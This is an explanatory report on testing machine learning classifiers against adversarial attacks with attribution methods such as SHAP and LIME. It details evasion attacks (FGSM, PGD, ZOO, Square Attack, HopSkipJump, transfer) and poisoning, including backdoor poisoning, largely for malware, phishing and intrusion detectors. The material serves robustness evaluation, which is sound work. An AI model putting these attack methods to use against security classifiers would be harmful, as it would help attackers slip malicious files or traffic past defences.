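# Evaluating the robustness of machine learning models under different attack scenarios with explanation-based diagnostics

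## What an attack, robustness and an explanation are

Researchers evaluate robustness with explanation-based diagnostics by attacking a trained machine learning model under several defined conditions and measuring how much performance it loses. They then apply explanation methods, which score each part of an input by its contribution to the model's output, to find which parts are involved in the failure. SHAP and LIME are the best known of these methods. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers and from security classifiers, which sort files, web pages or network traffic into harmful and harmless.

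The practice joins two lines of research. The older is adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on models and defences against them. By 2004, researchers had shown how to get past the linear classifiers in spam filters, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The field grew quickly after *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that a barely perceptible change to an image could make a deep neural network misclassify it. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different data.

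Explanation research developed largely separately from this, as a way to help people understand and debug models. In *SoK*, a review of explainable machine learning in computer security, Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) found that 58% of the studies they classified served the users of a model, such as malware analysts. Only 22.3% supported designers, who build and test the model and whose work includes robustness diagnostics.

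### Scores, labels and the decision boundary

A classifier maps an input to one of a fixed set of categories. The model receives each input as a list of numbers called features, such as pixel intensities in a photograph, word counts in an email, or section sizes in a program file. Training adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs match the known labels of a set of examples. The trained model then classifies unlabelled inputs.

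Most classifiers compute a score for each class, then use a fixed rule to convert the scores into a label, usually by choosing the class with the highest score. With only two classes, a single score and a threshold are enough. Many networks also use a function called softmax to convert these raw scores, called logits, into probabilities that sum to one. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the label switches.

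Take a model with three features, a, b and c, and the score

f(a, b, c) = 2a − b + 0.5c

The label is positive when the score exceeds zero. For the input (0.3, 0.1, 0.2), the score is 0.6 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.6, so the label is positive. If "positive" means "malicious", an attacker who wants this file to pass must lower the score to zero or below.

The score is worth examining because the label doesn't show most of an attack's effect. A change that lowers the score from 0.6 to 0.01 has nearly succeeded, even though the label stays the same.

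### Attacks and threat models

An evasion attack changes an input at test time so that a trained model makes a mistake. The changed input is called an adversarial example. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the standard example of a network that labels a picture of a panda correctly but mislabels a second picture that looks identical to the human eye.

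A poisoning attack changes the training data, and the resulting model errs. The crudest version flips the labels on some of the training examples. Vassilev and colleagues sort poisoning attacks by their effect:

- Availability poisoning degrades the model on inputs of every kind.
- Targeted poisoning changes the prediction on a few inputs that the attacker has picked out.
- Backdoor poisoning makes the model misclassify any input that carries a particular pattern, the trigger.

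An early availability attack targeted spam filters. The attacker planted spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail, and a filter trained on those messages began to block legitimate mail too.

"Evasion" and "poisoning" are too broad to define an experiment. A researcher also needs a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and at what stage. The attacker's knowledge makes a large difference. An attacker with white-box access sees the model's gradients. The gradient is the list of rates at which the score changes as each feature changes, and for the three-feature model it is the weights, (2, −1, 0.5). An attacker with score-based access sees only output scores, and one with decision-based access sees only predicted labels. Few real attackers have white-box access, but Vassilev and colleagues defend testing with it because it exposes a system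 to the worst-case adversary.

The changes an attacker can make depend on the data. Pixel values are almost continuous, so an attacker can change each one slightly. Text consists of discrete words, and an altered sentence should keep its meaning. An altered malware file has to remain a working program. Studies of network intrusion and phishing classifiers found that attacks designed for continuous data often produce impossible inputs, such as traffic that no network could carry.

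Real attackers may also use no mathematics. Vassilev and colleagues describe an analysis of a commercial phishing detector in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images. These changes don't require a gradient, so a robustness test built only on gradients would leave them out.

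### The perturbation budget and what it does to a score

Any classifier will fail if the attacker may replace the whole input, so a robustness test limits the change. This limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε, and it depends on how the size of the change is measured. L0 counts the features that have changed. L2 is the straight-line distance between the original input and the altered one. L-infinity, the most common choice for images, is the largest change to any single feature. Under an L-infinity budget of 0.2, the attacker may change every feature at once, each by up to 0.2 in either direction.

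Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a practical reason for this measure. An 8-bit image file discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range. A classifier should therefore ignore changes below that size, even when they affect every pixel.

For a linear score, the worst change within the budget lowers each feature that has a positive weight by ε and raises each feature that has a negative weight by ε. The score then falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. In the three-feature model, the absolute weights sum to 3.5, so a budget of 0.2 lowers the score by 0.7. The input moves from (0.3, 0.1, 0.2) to (0.1, 0.3, 0), the score drops from 0.6 to −0.1, and the label flips. Feature a accounts for 0.4 of the 0.7 drop. The smallest budget that flips this label is 0.6 / 3.5, or about 0.17.

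Random changes of the same size do much less harm. Of the eight ways to move all three features by exactly 0.2 up or down, only one flips the label, and the next worst leaves the score at 0.1. A test with random noise is therefore a poor substitute for a test with an attack.

The gap grows with the number of features. With n features and an average absolute weight of m, the worst-case shift is εmn, whereas random changes mostly cancel. Suppose a model has 10,000 features with an average absolute weight of 0.1. A budget of 0.01 per feature can then move its score by 10. Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated the effect on logistic regression, which passes a linear score through an S-shaped function. Their model had an error rate of 1.6% when telling handwritten 3s from 7s. The worst-case change at ε = 0.25, with pixel values from 0 to 1, raised the error rate to 99%.

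Deep networks are not linear, but near any given input the gradient plays the same role as the weights in a linear model, and most white-box attacks follow it.

Robustness is the degree to which a model keeps its performance under attack. A claim of robustness means little without a threat model and a budget. The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack at a given budget. If the correct label for the input above is "positive", the input counts as correctly classified at ε = 0.1, where the score falls only to 0.25, but as misclassified at ε = 0.2.

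### Attributions, baselines and additivity

Explanations come in many forms, including rules and example cases, but robustness studies mostly use attributions. An attribution scores each input feature by its contribution to one prediction. Attributions are local because they concern a single input, and post hoc because the researcher computes them for a model that already exists.

A contribution is measured by comparison. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) observe in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that when people blame a cause, they implicitly compare the outcome with what would have happened without it. The baseline is an input that represents this absence, such as a black picture for an image model or a vector of zeros for a text model.

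Many attribution methods are designed to satisfy additivity, also called completeness or local accuracy, which means that the attributions sum to the model's output at the input minus its output at the baseline. With a baseline of (0, 0, 0), the three-feature model's baseline output is zero, and the attributions for the input (0.3, 0.1, 0.2) are 0.6, −0.1 and 0.1. They sum to 0.6, which equals the difference between the two outputs.

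Additivity alone is a weak requirement. The attributions 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 also sum to 0.6, but they are wrong about every feature. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model's output depends on, and this is much harder to check than additivity.

### How the main methods compute attributions

The plain gradient method requires the least computation. One backward pass through the network gives the sensitivity of the score to each feature. For the three-feature model, the gradient is (2, −1, 0.5) for every input. Multiplying each entry by the feature's value gives 0.6, −0.1 and 0.1, which are additive here only because the model is linear.

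Gradients break down where a function has gone flat. Sundararajan and colleagues use a one-variable network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the gradient method gives x no credit, although x is the only thing that raised the output. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, follows a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, averages the gradient along the way and multiplies by the distance that the feature has travelled:

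IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

In the flat example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average gradient is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so x receives the full credit of 1. The method is additive by construction and needs roughly 20 to 300 gradient computations per input.

LIME needs no gradients at all. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work on any classifier that returns an output for a given input. It proceeds as follows:

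1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a document or patches of similar pixels in an image.
2. Create many variants by removing random parts, for instance by deleting words or greying out patches.
3. Run the model on every variant and record its output.
4. Weight each variant by its closeness to the original input.
5. Fit a linear model to the weighted results, usually with a cap on the number of parts it may use.

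The coefficients of the fitted model are the attributions. LIME recovers 0.6, −0.1 and 0.1 for the three-feature model if "removing" a feature means setting it to zero and there is no cap, because the model is then already linear. This is not guaranteed for a deep network. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation where a model is highly non-linear even close to the input. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the sampled variants and reporting the result with the explanation.

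SHAP comes from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among the players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as players and the model's output as the payoff. Start from the baseline, switch the features to their actual values one at a time, and note how much the score changes at each step. Then average each feature's change over every possible order. As a formula over subsets S of the d features, with v(S) for the score when only the features in S are present:

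φᵢ = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all subsets S that leave out feature i, and the factorials give the fraction of feature orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i.

In the three-feature model, switching on a adds 0.6 whatever the order. The order matters when features interact. One example is a score equal to the smaller of two features, with the input at (1, 3) and the baseline at (0, 0). Whichever feature is switched on first adds nothing, and the second adds 1, so SHAP gives each of them 0.5. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the feature with value 1, because it is the smaller one all along the straight path from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues, who constructed this case, call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer over the other.

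LIME and SHAP are closely related. Lundberg and Lee proved that a LIME-style regression returns exact Shapley values if it weights the variants in one particular way and has no penalty for complexity. LIME's default weights are different, and its attributions need not be additive.

Exact SHAP values require a score for every subset of features. For d features that is 2^d evaluations, which is generally infeasible beyond about 20 features (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*). Software for general models therefore samples the subsets, so two runs on the same input can differ slightly. Tree-based models, which are common in security work, have a fast exact algorithm. Filling in "absent" features from a baseline creates hybrid inputs, some of which are unlike anything in the training data, so the attributions depend partly on how the model behaves on inputs it never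 encounters in use.

### How much the baseline matters

Shift the baseline of the three-feature model from zero to 0.2 for every feature. The baseline score becomes 0.3, which leaves only 0.3 to share out. For a linear model with independent features, each SHAP value is the weight times the difference between the feature's value and its baseline value, and the results change a good deal:

| Feature | Weight | Input | SHAP value, baseline 0 | SHAP value, baseline 0.2 | Attacked input, ε = 0.2 |
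|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| b | −1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| c | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Score or sum | | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.1 |

The attribution for feature b changes sign between the two columns. The feature's value is 0.1, which is above the baseline of zero and below the baseline of 0.2, so it counts against the positive label in the first case and in favour of it in the second. Both columns are correct for the same model and input, but they use different baselines.

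Sarpong and Commey argue that no attribution method is free of such assumptions and that studies should report them. They also cite earlier work that compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. An experiment that compares attributions before and after an attack therefore has to keep the method and the baseline fixed, so that changes in either are not mistaken for effects of the attack.

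### The two questions of the experiment

The experiment measures how far performance falls under each attack. For the single input above, the attack succeeds at a budget of about 0.17. Over a whole test set, the result is a robust accuracy for each threat model and budget.

This report also examines what explanations add to robust accuracy, which measures the size of a failure but does not show which features were involved. Earlier work gives some reason to expect explanations to identify those features. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. The accuracy figure did not reveal that the classifier was relying on words such as "Posting", which has no connection to either subject, but LIME did. That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged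 to the atheism class.

Whether this carries over to attacks is less certain. In *Robust Explainability*, Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) describe an ideal in which attributions change little under small, harmless changes to the input but markedly when an attack changes the prediction. The change in attributions between a clean input and its attacked version is called explanation drift. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, survey attacks that break this pattern. Some change the explanation drastically without changing the prediction, while certain backdoor attacks change the prediction and leave the explanation much the same. A researcher who wants to use drift as a sign of model failure, or the reverse, therefore has to show that the two occur together for the model and attack being studied.

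## Choosing the attack settings

A robust accuracy figure applies only to one threat model and one budget, so an evaluator comparing attack scenarios has to state exactly how they differ. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that stating the threat model also makes a robustness claim testable. Without a stated threat model, either no experiment can contradict the claim or almost any experiment can. In practice the evaluator has six settings to choose, and each combination of values is one possible test.

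| Setting | What the evaluator decides | Common values |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Which errors count as a success | Any wrong label; one particular wrong label |
| Access | What the attacker sees of the model | Gradients; scores; labels; only a substitute model |
| Budget | How far an input may move, and in which measure | A series of ε values, starting at zero |
| Changeable features | Which columns, pixels or words the attacker controls | All of them; a list drawn up by an expert |
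| Queries | How often the attacker may run the model | One; a few hundred; many thousands |
| Knowledge | Whether the attacker knows the defence and the explanation method | Neither; the defence only; both |

Choosing the attacker's goal needs more care than it usually gets. Carlini and colleagues point out that for a malware detector, the only error of interest may be a malicious program that passes as benign. A success rate that also counts benign programs labelled malicious would then include errors this attacker doesn't want.

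There are two ways to use a budget. The evaluator can fix ε and look for the changed input x′ that does the most damage, or drop the limit and look for the smallest change that causes an error. With D for the measure of size, L for the loss (a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label y) and f for the model, these are

max L(f(x′), y) subject to D(x, x′) ≤ ε

min D(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ y

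For the three-feature model of the previous section, the first search at ε = 0.2 returns an input with a score of −0.1, and the second returns a distance of about 0.17. Some attacks run the first search and others run the second, which affects how to enter their results in a table of robust accuracy.

Which features an attacker can change depends heavily on the data. In *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*, Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024) had a domain expert identify these features for three datasets. The attacker could change 109 of the 115 features that describe Twitter users, 45 of the 74 in intensive-care records and 9 of the 23 in records of video streams.

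When setting the attacker's knowledge, Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which is to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may keep a small secret, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each input, if it is easy to replace and queries cannot reveal it. If the defender uses SHAP values to spot attacked inputs, the explanation method is part of the defence, so the principle covers it too. Some attacks optimise the explanation along with the label. Many studies, however, do not test against a defence at all. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, reviewed 53 studies of attacks on tabular models, which classify rows of a table, and found that only 19 tested their attack against any defence.

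### One change at a time

Two goals, four kinds of access, ten budgets, two lists of changeable features, three query limits and two levels of knowledge already make 960 combinations, and nobody runs them all. Evaluators usually pick one combination as a reference and change one setting at a time from there, so that only that setting can explain a difference in the result.

In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) ran several attacks on network intrusion classifiers through one pipeline and changed only the step that alters the data. As a control for their evasion attack, they added random noise with the same budget ε, so that the two runs differed only in the direction of the change. One of their models was TabICL, a pretrained model that reads labelled rows together with the row it has to classify. On the CIC-IDS2017 traffic data at ε = 0.05, the attack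 changed TabICL's prediction 35 percentage points more often than noise did. At ε = 0.50 the difference was 0.6 points, because noise alone had become almost as harmful, so the attack's success rate at that budget would be misleading without the control.

*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026) compares five attacks on phishing and intrusion classifiers, but its results are harder to interpret because the three attacks that need no gradients differ in both access and number of queries. On phishing data with 48 features, one of these attacks made 980 queries per input at each budget and another made 150. The third ran on 120 test inputs instead of 300 because it required more computation. Rajhans and Khawarev acknowledge both mismatches and treat the ranking of the attacks as more reliable than the exact gaps between them.

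Varying one setting at a time can mislead, because the effect of a setting can depend on the others. On Nassiri and colleagues' second dataset, N-BaIoT, the attack's advantage over noise against TabICL grew from 0.1 points at ε = 0.05 to 51 points at ε = 0.50, the opposite of the trend on their first dataset. The series is therefore worth repeating from at least one other reference cell.

### Gradient access: FGSM and PGD

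The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, is the cheapest attack in common use. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every feature by the full budget in that direction:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues used on handwritten 3s and 7s, needs one forward and one backward pass through the network. The same gradient works for every value of ε. The method returns a modified input whether or not the predicted label changes. It is exact on the three-feature model because the gradient is the same everywhere. In a deep network, the gradient at x may be a poor predictor of the loss at the largest perturbations ε allows.

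Projected gradient descent, PGD, deals with this by taking small steps and computing the gradient again after each one. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, describe it as the most popular white-box attack. For an L-infinity budget, one step of size η is

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = P( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + η · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x⁽ᵏ⁾), y)) )

The projection P pulls any feature that has moved more than ε from its original value back to that limit, and keeps every feature within its legal range, such as 0 to 1 for a pixel. The attack starts from either the original input or a random point within the budget. With η = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, the first step moves the three-feature input from (0.3, 0.1, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.2, 0.1), where the score is 0.25, and the second moves it to (0.1, 0.3, 0), where the score is −0.1. A third step would move every feature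 past the limit, and the projection would return the input to (0.1, 0.3, 0).

Each step requires one forward and one backward pass, so 100 steps take 100 times as much computation as FGSM, and every restart from a new random point adds another full run. The step size matters as much as the number of steps. Rajhans and Khawarev's default was ten steps of 0.01 with budgets up to 0.3, so no feature could move more than 0.1 from its starting value, even when the budget allowed more. Croce and Hein's variant, Auto-PGD, sets the step size automatically. It starts with a step of 2ε and checks its progress at fixed points in the run. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best input so far.

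*Testing the limits* (Zarras, 2025) notes that a white-box attack must reproduce the model's preprocessing exactly, including any resizing or normalisation, or the gradient will be wrong.

### Score access: ZOO and Square Attack

An attacker who sees only scores can still estimate a gradient by nudging one feature at a time. Chen (2017), in *ZOO*, built an attack on this idea that needs no substitute model. In the simple form that Rajhans and Khawarev used, with δ for a small nudge and eⱼ for a change to feature j alone, the estimate is

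ĝⱼ = ( L(f(x + δeⱼ), y) − L(f(x), y) ) / δ

Four queries are enough to recover the weights of the three-feature model. The original input scores 0.6. Raising a by 0.01 gives 0.62, raising b gives 0.59 and raising c gives 0.605. Dividing the changes in score by 0.01 gives the weights 2, −1 and 0.5, which the attack can then use to take the same steps as FGSM or PGD.

A full gradient estimate takes d + 1 queries for d features. Rajhans and Khawarev re-estimated the gradient 20 times, which makes 220 queries per input at each budget for a dataset with 10 features and 1,680 for one with 83. A 32 by 32 pixel colour image has 3,072 values, so a single estimate would take 3,073 queries. Chen's version therefore updates randomly sampled coordinates, favours the important ones and searches in a space of fewer dimensions. ZOO also depends on a score that changes when the input changes slightly. Tree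 ensembles often give the same score before and after a small change, and ZOO's failure to find a direction can then be mistaken for robustness.

Square Attack does without gradients altogether. It is a random search:

1. Choose a random patch of the input and set its values to the edge of the budget, +ε or −ε away from the original.
2. Query the model.
3. Keep the change if the loss has gone up, and otherwise discard it.
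4. Repeat with a new patch, usually a smaller one as the search goes on.

In an image the patches are squares, which gives the attack its name. A table row has no two-dimensional layout, so the attack changes a random group of features instead. In a lucky run on the three-feature model, the attack might first lower a to 0.1, which brings the score from 0.6 to 0.2, and keep the change. It might then try raising c to 0.4 and discard that change because it would bring the score back up to 0.3. Raising b to 0.3 then brings the score to exactly zero, and the label flips.

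Square Attack uses one query per trial, regardless of the number of features, and returns the most damaging input it finds within the query limit. Longer searches find more damaging inputs, so a result is hard to interpret without that limit. Rajhans and Khawarev stopped at 150 queries. Croce and Hein allow 5,000 in AutoAttack, their standard set of four attacks. AutoAttack also runs up to 1,900 gradient-based iterations on an input that withstands all four.

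### Label access: HopSkipJump

With labels alone, the attacker gets no warning that an attack is close to success. HopSkipJump gets round this by starting from an input that the model already misclassifies and working back towards the original:

1. Find any misclassified input, for instance by adding heavy noise.
2. Halve the distance between it and the original repeatedly, checking the label each time, until the point lies right beside the decision boundary.
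3. Add B small random vectors u₁ … u_B to that point and query the label of each result.
4. Average the vectors, counting those that gave the wrong label as positive and the rest as negative. This estimates the direction that leads most directly away from the boundary, into the region of wrong labels.
5. Take a step in that direction and go back to step 2.

With φ_b equal to +1 for a wrong label and −1 for the correct one, and δ for the size of the random displacement, the estimate in step 4 is

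g = (1/B) Σ φ_b · u_b, where φ_b comes from querying x_boundary + δu_b

After the step away from the boundary, the straight line back to the original input usually meets the boundary at a point closer to the original than before. Suppose the attack on the three-feature model starts from (0, 0.5, 0), which has a score of −0.5. The line from there to the original input crosses the boundary near (0.14, 0.32, 0.09), where the largest change to any feature is 0.22, a little over a budget of 0.2. The boundary can be reached with a largest change of only 0.17, so another round or two could bring the attack within the budget.

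HopSkipJump carries out the second search, for the smallest change. It returns a misclassified input and its distance from the original, and the evaluator counts how many of these distances lie within each budget. The number of queries it uses varies widely. Rajhans and Khawarev used eight rounds with 20 random vectors each, which is 160 queries, not counting the halving steps. Itzhakev and colleagues let the attack run much longer against four tree-based models on each of their three datasets, and the average passed 100,000 queries per input in eleven of the twelve cases. Both studies report results for HopSkipJump, but an operator who limits queries would stop the longer attack well before it finished.

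### Transfer from a substitute model

The last option avoids querying the target during the search. The attacker trains a substitute model, runs a white-box attack on it and submits the result to the target, hoping that both models make the same mistake.

Nassiri and colleagues first trained a small neural network, the substitute, to reproduce the target's output probabilities, which requires access to the target's scores but not its gradients. They then ran 50 steps of PGD on the substitute, starting with a step size of ε/4 and halving it every ten steps. Finally, they ran the target on each changed row and counted only the target's errors. The substitute's predictions matched the target's on 98–99% of unchanged inputs. At ε = 0.50 on N-BaIoT, the attack changed the prediction of XGBoost, a widely used tree ensemble, for 65% of rows, compared with 26% for random noise.

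High agreement on clean inputs therefore doesn't guarantee that an attack will transfer. In the three-feature model, for example, an attack with an L-infinity budget depends only on the signs of the gradient. A substitute with weights of 1.5, −0.7 and 0.9 produces the same attack as the true weights, but one with the wrong sign for any feature produces an attack that doesn't change the label at ε = 0.2.

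A transfer attack sends the target one query per attacked input, apart from any used to train the substitute, but the attacker needs data to train that substitute. Itzhakev and colleagues gave their attacker a separate dataset from the same source as the target's training data and equally large, up to 62,848 rows, which is a generous assumption. Against the Twitter classifiers, HopSkipJump succeeded every time. Transfer attacks that changed randomly chosen features fooled the target on 3–14% of inputs. Choosing features by their SHAP importance in the attacker's own model raised the rate to 20–86%, which shows that attributions can guide attacks as well as diagnose them.

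Transfer was also faster, taking about 244 seconds for one input compared with 518 for the query-based attacks. Training takes about 240 of the 244 seconds, and the attacker does it only once, so a second input would take about three seconds.

### Which attacks to run

The type of model limits which attacks are suitable. Tree ensembles have no useful gradient, so Rajhans and Khawarev recommend Square Attack as the main test for them, with HopSkipJump as a complement. They also recommend taking the headline figure from the strongest attack available. They ran only FGSM and PGD on their neural network, reasoning that an attacker who can see gradients has no reason to use a weaker method.

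In principle, a white-box test doesn't need a separate score-based attack, since a white-box attacker also sees the model's scores. In practice, a model's gradients can be misleading. Croce and Hein attribute many poor evaluations of neural networks to reliance on PGD and its weaker variants, and they included the score-based Square Attack in AutoAttack for this reason. A few hundred score-based queries per input add little computation to a white-box test.

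### Records that could not exist

All of these attacks treat features as independent numbers, which suits pixels fairly well but not network flows, whose features depend on one another. Take a flow of 10 packets and 6,000 bytes in a dataset where the standard deviation of the byte count is 50,000. Evaluators usually rescale such features to units of one standard deviation, so a budget of 0.3 allows 15,000 extra bytes. If the attack adds them and leaves the packet count alone, the record describes packets averaging 2,100 bytes, but an ordinary Ethernet packet carries at most 1,500. If the table also has a column for mean packet size, that column still reads 600 and contradicts the other two.

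The conditions that a valid record has to meet fall into four groups, as set out in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023):

- Mutability: some features are out of the attacker's reach, such as a date of birth.
- Boundaries: each feature has a lowest and a highest possible value.
- Types: a packet count is a whole number, and a category must be one of those on the list.
- Relations: some features limit or determine others. A bank customer cannot have more open accounts than accounts in total.

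Mutability, boundaries and types are easy to enforce. The attack leaves fixed features unchanged, clips the others to their allowed ranges and rounds integer features to whole numbers. Relations between features are harder to enforce. One method adds a penalty to the attack's objective when a record breaks a relation. For example, if a record has more open accounts than total accounts, the penalty is the difference. *CaFA* (2025) first runs an attack suited to tabular data, then uses a logic solver to move the result to a record that satisfies the rules. Itzhakev and colleagues lacked some of the data needed to calculate their clinical scores, so they trained regression models to predict each dependent feature from the others and updated it after every change. This works only if the dependent features don't also depend on one another.

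Of the 53 studies that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed, 44 dealt with validity in some form, but only 28 dealt with relations between features, and only 13 covered fixed features, structure (ranges and types) and relations together. Even 28 may be too high, since a year earlier *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) had found support for such relations in just one line of earlier work. The counts probably differ partly because the review also includes generative models that only imitate the training data. Dyrmishi and colleagues cite a finding that up to 99% of the records from such models can break the rules.

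*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the rules for altering records can affect an attack's success rate. Silva and colleagues used HopSkipJump to attack a tree-based intrusion classifier on 1,000 network flows. Without rules, the attack changed 81.8% of predictions, but many of the altered records were nonsense, with values as high as 247,739 in connection-state columns that may hold only 0 or 1. When Silva and colleagues rounded the results and allowed only one state per flow, the success rate fell to 42.9%.

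Valid attacks can still be strong. In the same experiment, A2PM changed 89.2% of predictions while keeping to the rules. This method is designed for tables and changes values only within patterns found in real data. HopSkipJump probably did worse under the rules because Silva and colleagues applied them only after the search had finished, and this correction undid many of its successes.

### Feature space and problem space

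An attack in feature space edits the numbers that the model receives, so it can produce a record that passes every rule on the list but that no attacker could create. An attack in problem space edits the real object, such as a program, a web page or a stream of packets, and the usual software then computes the features. The resulting record is valid by construction as long as the object still works as intended. However, problem-space attacks are harder to control, because one edit to the object usually changes several features, and there is generally no way to work back from a desired set of feature values to an object that has them.

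How freely an attacker can change features depends on the task. Rajhans and Khawarev argue that phishing attackers come close to complete freedom because they build the page and control most features of its address. In network traffic, many features are determined by others. Nassiri and colleagues let their attack change every feature, so they describe their results as vulnerability in "model space" and make no claim about traffic that anyone could send.

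The result of an unconstrained attack in feature space is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the real risk. It can overstate the risk for tabular data, because every successful change may produce an impossible record. Carlini and colleagues thought that a model which fails against norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones, but this is more plausible for images than for tables, where it is doubtful. The result can also understate the risk. A malware author, for example, only needs the program to still run, and may change a file far more than any norm budget allows. Impossible records also affect the diagnosis, because attributions computed on them may point to a weakness that no attacker can exploit.

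### How studies measure validity

The simplest measure is the share of changed records that satisfy a written list of rules. Its reliability depends on the quality of that list. *TabularBench* (2024), a robustness benchmark for tabular neural networks, discards records that break its rules. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) separates three questions that a single figure tends to combine: whether a record obeys the stated rules, whether it is plausible given real data, and whether some raw network event could have produced it. Its experiments cover only the first question.

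Silva and colleagues' tool, AURORA, instead discounts an attack's success as its records move past a distance threshold, and adds a penalty for each broken rule. For HopSkipJump without rules, the discount lowers the misclassification rate from 81.8% to 0.12%. One gap in the method is that the penalty, as they define it, applies only beyond the threshold, so an invalid record close to the original keeps its full weight. Another is that the rules don't yet cover relations between features.

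An evaluator also can't learn from a discount what a valid attack would have achieved. AURORA combines its results into a robustness score from 0 to 100. In the worst-case setting, the classifier scored 73 against the discounted attacks, which counts as "robust", but only 13 against attacks that kept to the rules. Silva and colleagues present the higher figure as a warning about how a user can misjudge a model.

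Itzhakev and colleagues measure plausibility with anomaly detectors trained on normal records of the class the model assigned to the attacked input. They set the false alarm rate below 5%. On the Twitter data, one detector flagged every successful input from the boundary attack, an older label-based method, but at most about half of those from HopSkipJump. Detection rates were mostly below 25% for transfer attacks guided by feature importance. The attacks with the highest success rates were often the easiest to detect. A low anomaly rate is weaker evidence of plausibility than passing a rule check, because a record can look typical and still be impossible.

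Plausibility may not be a requirement. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that researchers disagree on this point, with some holding that a visible change is a genuine threat as long as it is feasible and the attacker profits from it. On that view, the natural budget is cost. One credit-scoring study in their review measured success by the money the bank lost.

### Budgets for text

Text has no obvious ε because words can't be changed by small numeric amounts. Silva and colleagues describe attacks on text as changes to characters, words or sentences that leave the text readable. Evaluators limit these changes by capping the number of edited characters or the share of replaced words, or by requiring a minimum similarity in meaning, measured with a separate language model.

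None of these fully replaces a norm. "The drug is now safe" and "The drug is not safe" differ by one letter and mean opposite things, while a good paraphrase may replace nearly every word and keep the meaning. Similarity models handle paraphrases better but also make errors, so in a careful study people also read a sample of the changed texts and judge whether the original label still applies. If it doesn't, the model's new answer may be correct, and the case should not count as a successful attack.

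The same kinds of access apply to text, although gradients are harder to use. A gradient can indicate which word matters most, but a step along it rarely produces another real word. Most text attacks therefore search a list of permitted replacements, and their effort is measured by the number of queries.

The type of edit also affects how well explanations can be compared before and after an attack. If an edit replaces one word with another, the attributions still line up position by position. Insertions and deletions shift the positions, and a rewritten sentence may have no counterpart for many of the original words. An evaluator who intends to compare attributions should consider this when choosing the permitted edits, because it determines whether explanation drift has a clear meaning.

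## Testing models trained on poisoned data

A poisoning attack acts during training, so testing it requires a second model. The evaluator trains two models with the same architecture and settings, one on clean data and one on a poisoned copy, and runs both on clean test data. The share of training examples the attacker changes, p, replaces the perturbation budget ε as the measure of attack strength.

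A poisoning test compares attributions for the same input from a clean model and a poisoned one, whereas an evasion test compares attributions for two inputs to one model. If the software explains whichever class a model predicts, a changed prediction reverses the signs of the attributions, so the evaluator should explain the same class for both models. SHAP's baseline often comes from a sample of the training data, which the attacker has altered for the poisoned model, so both models should use the same clean sample.

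### Retraining changes explanations by itself

Suppose two features, a and b, have equal values in every training example. The scores 2a, 2b and a + b then fit the data equally well. For an input with a = b = 0.3 and a baseline of zero, all the credit (0.6) goes to a under the first score and to b under the second, while under the third each gets 0.3. The random seed, which sets, for example, the initial weights and the order of the examples, may determine which of these scores the model learns. A clean model and a poisoned one could therefore differ in this way even if the poison had no effect.

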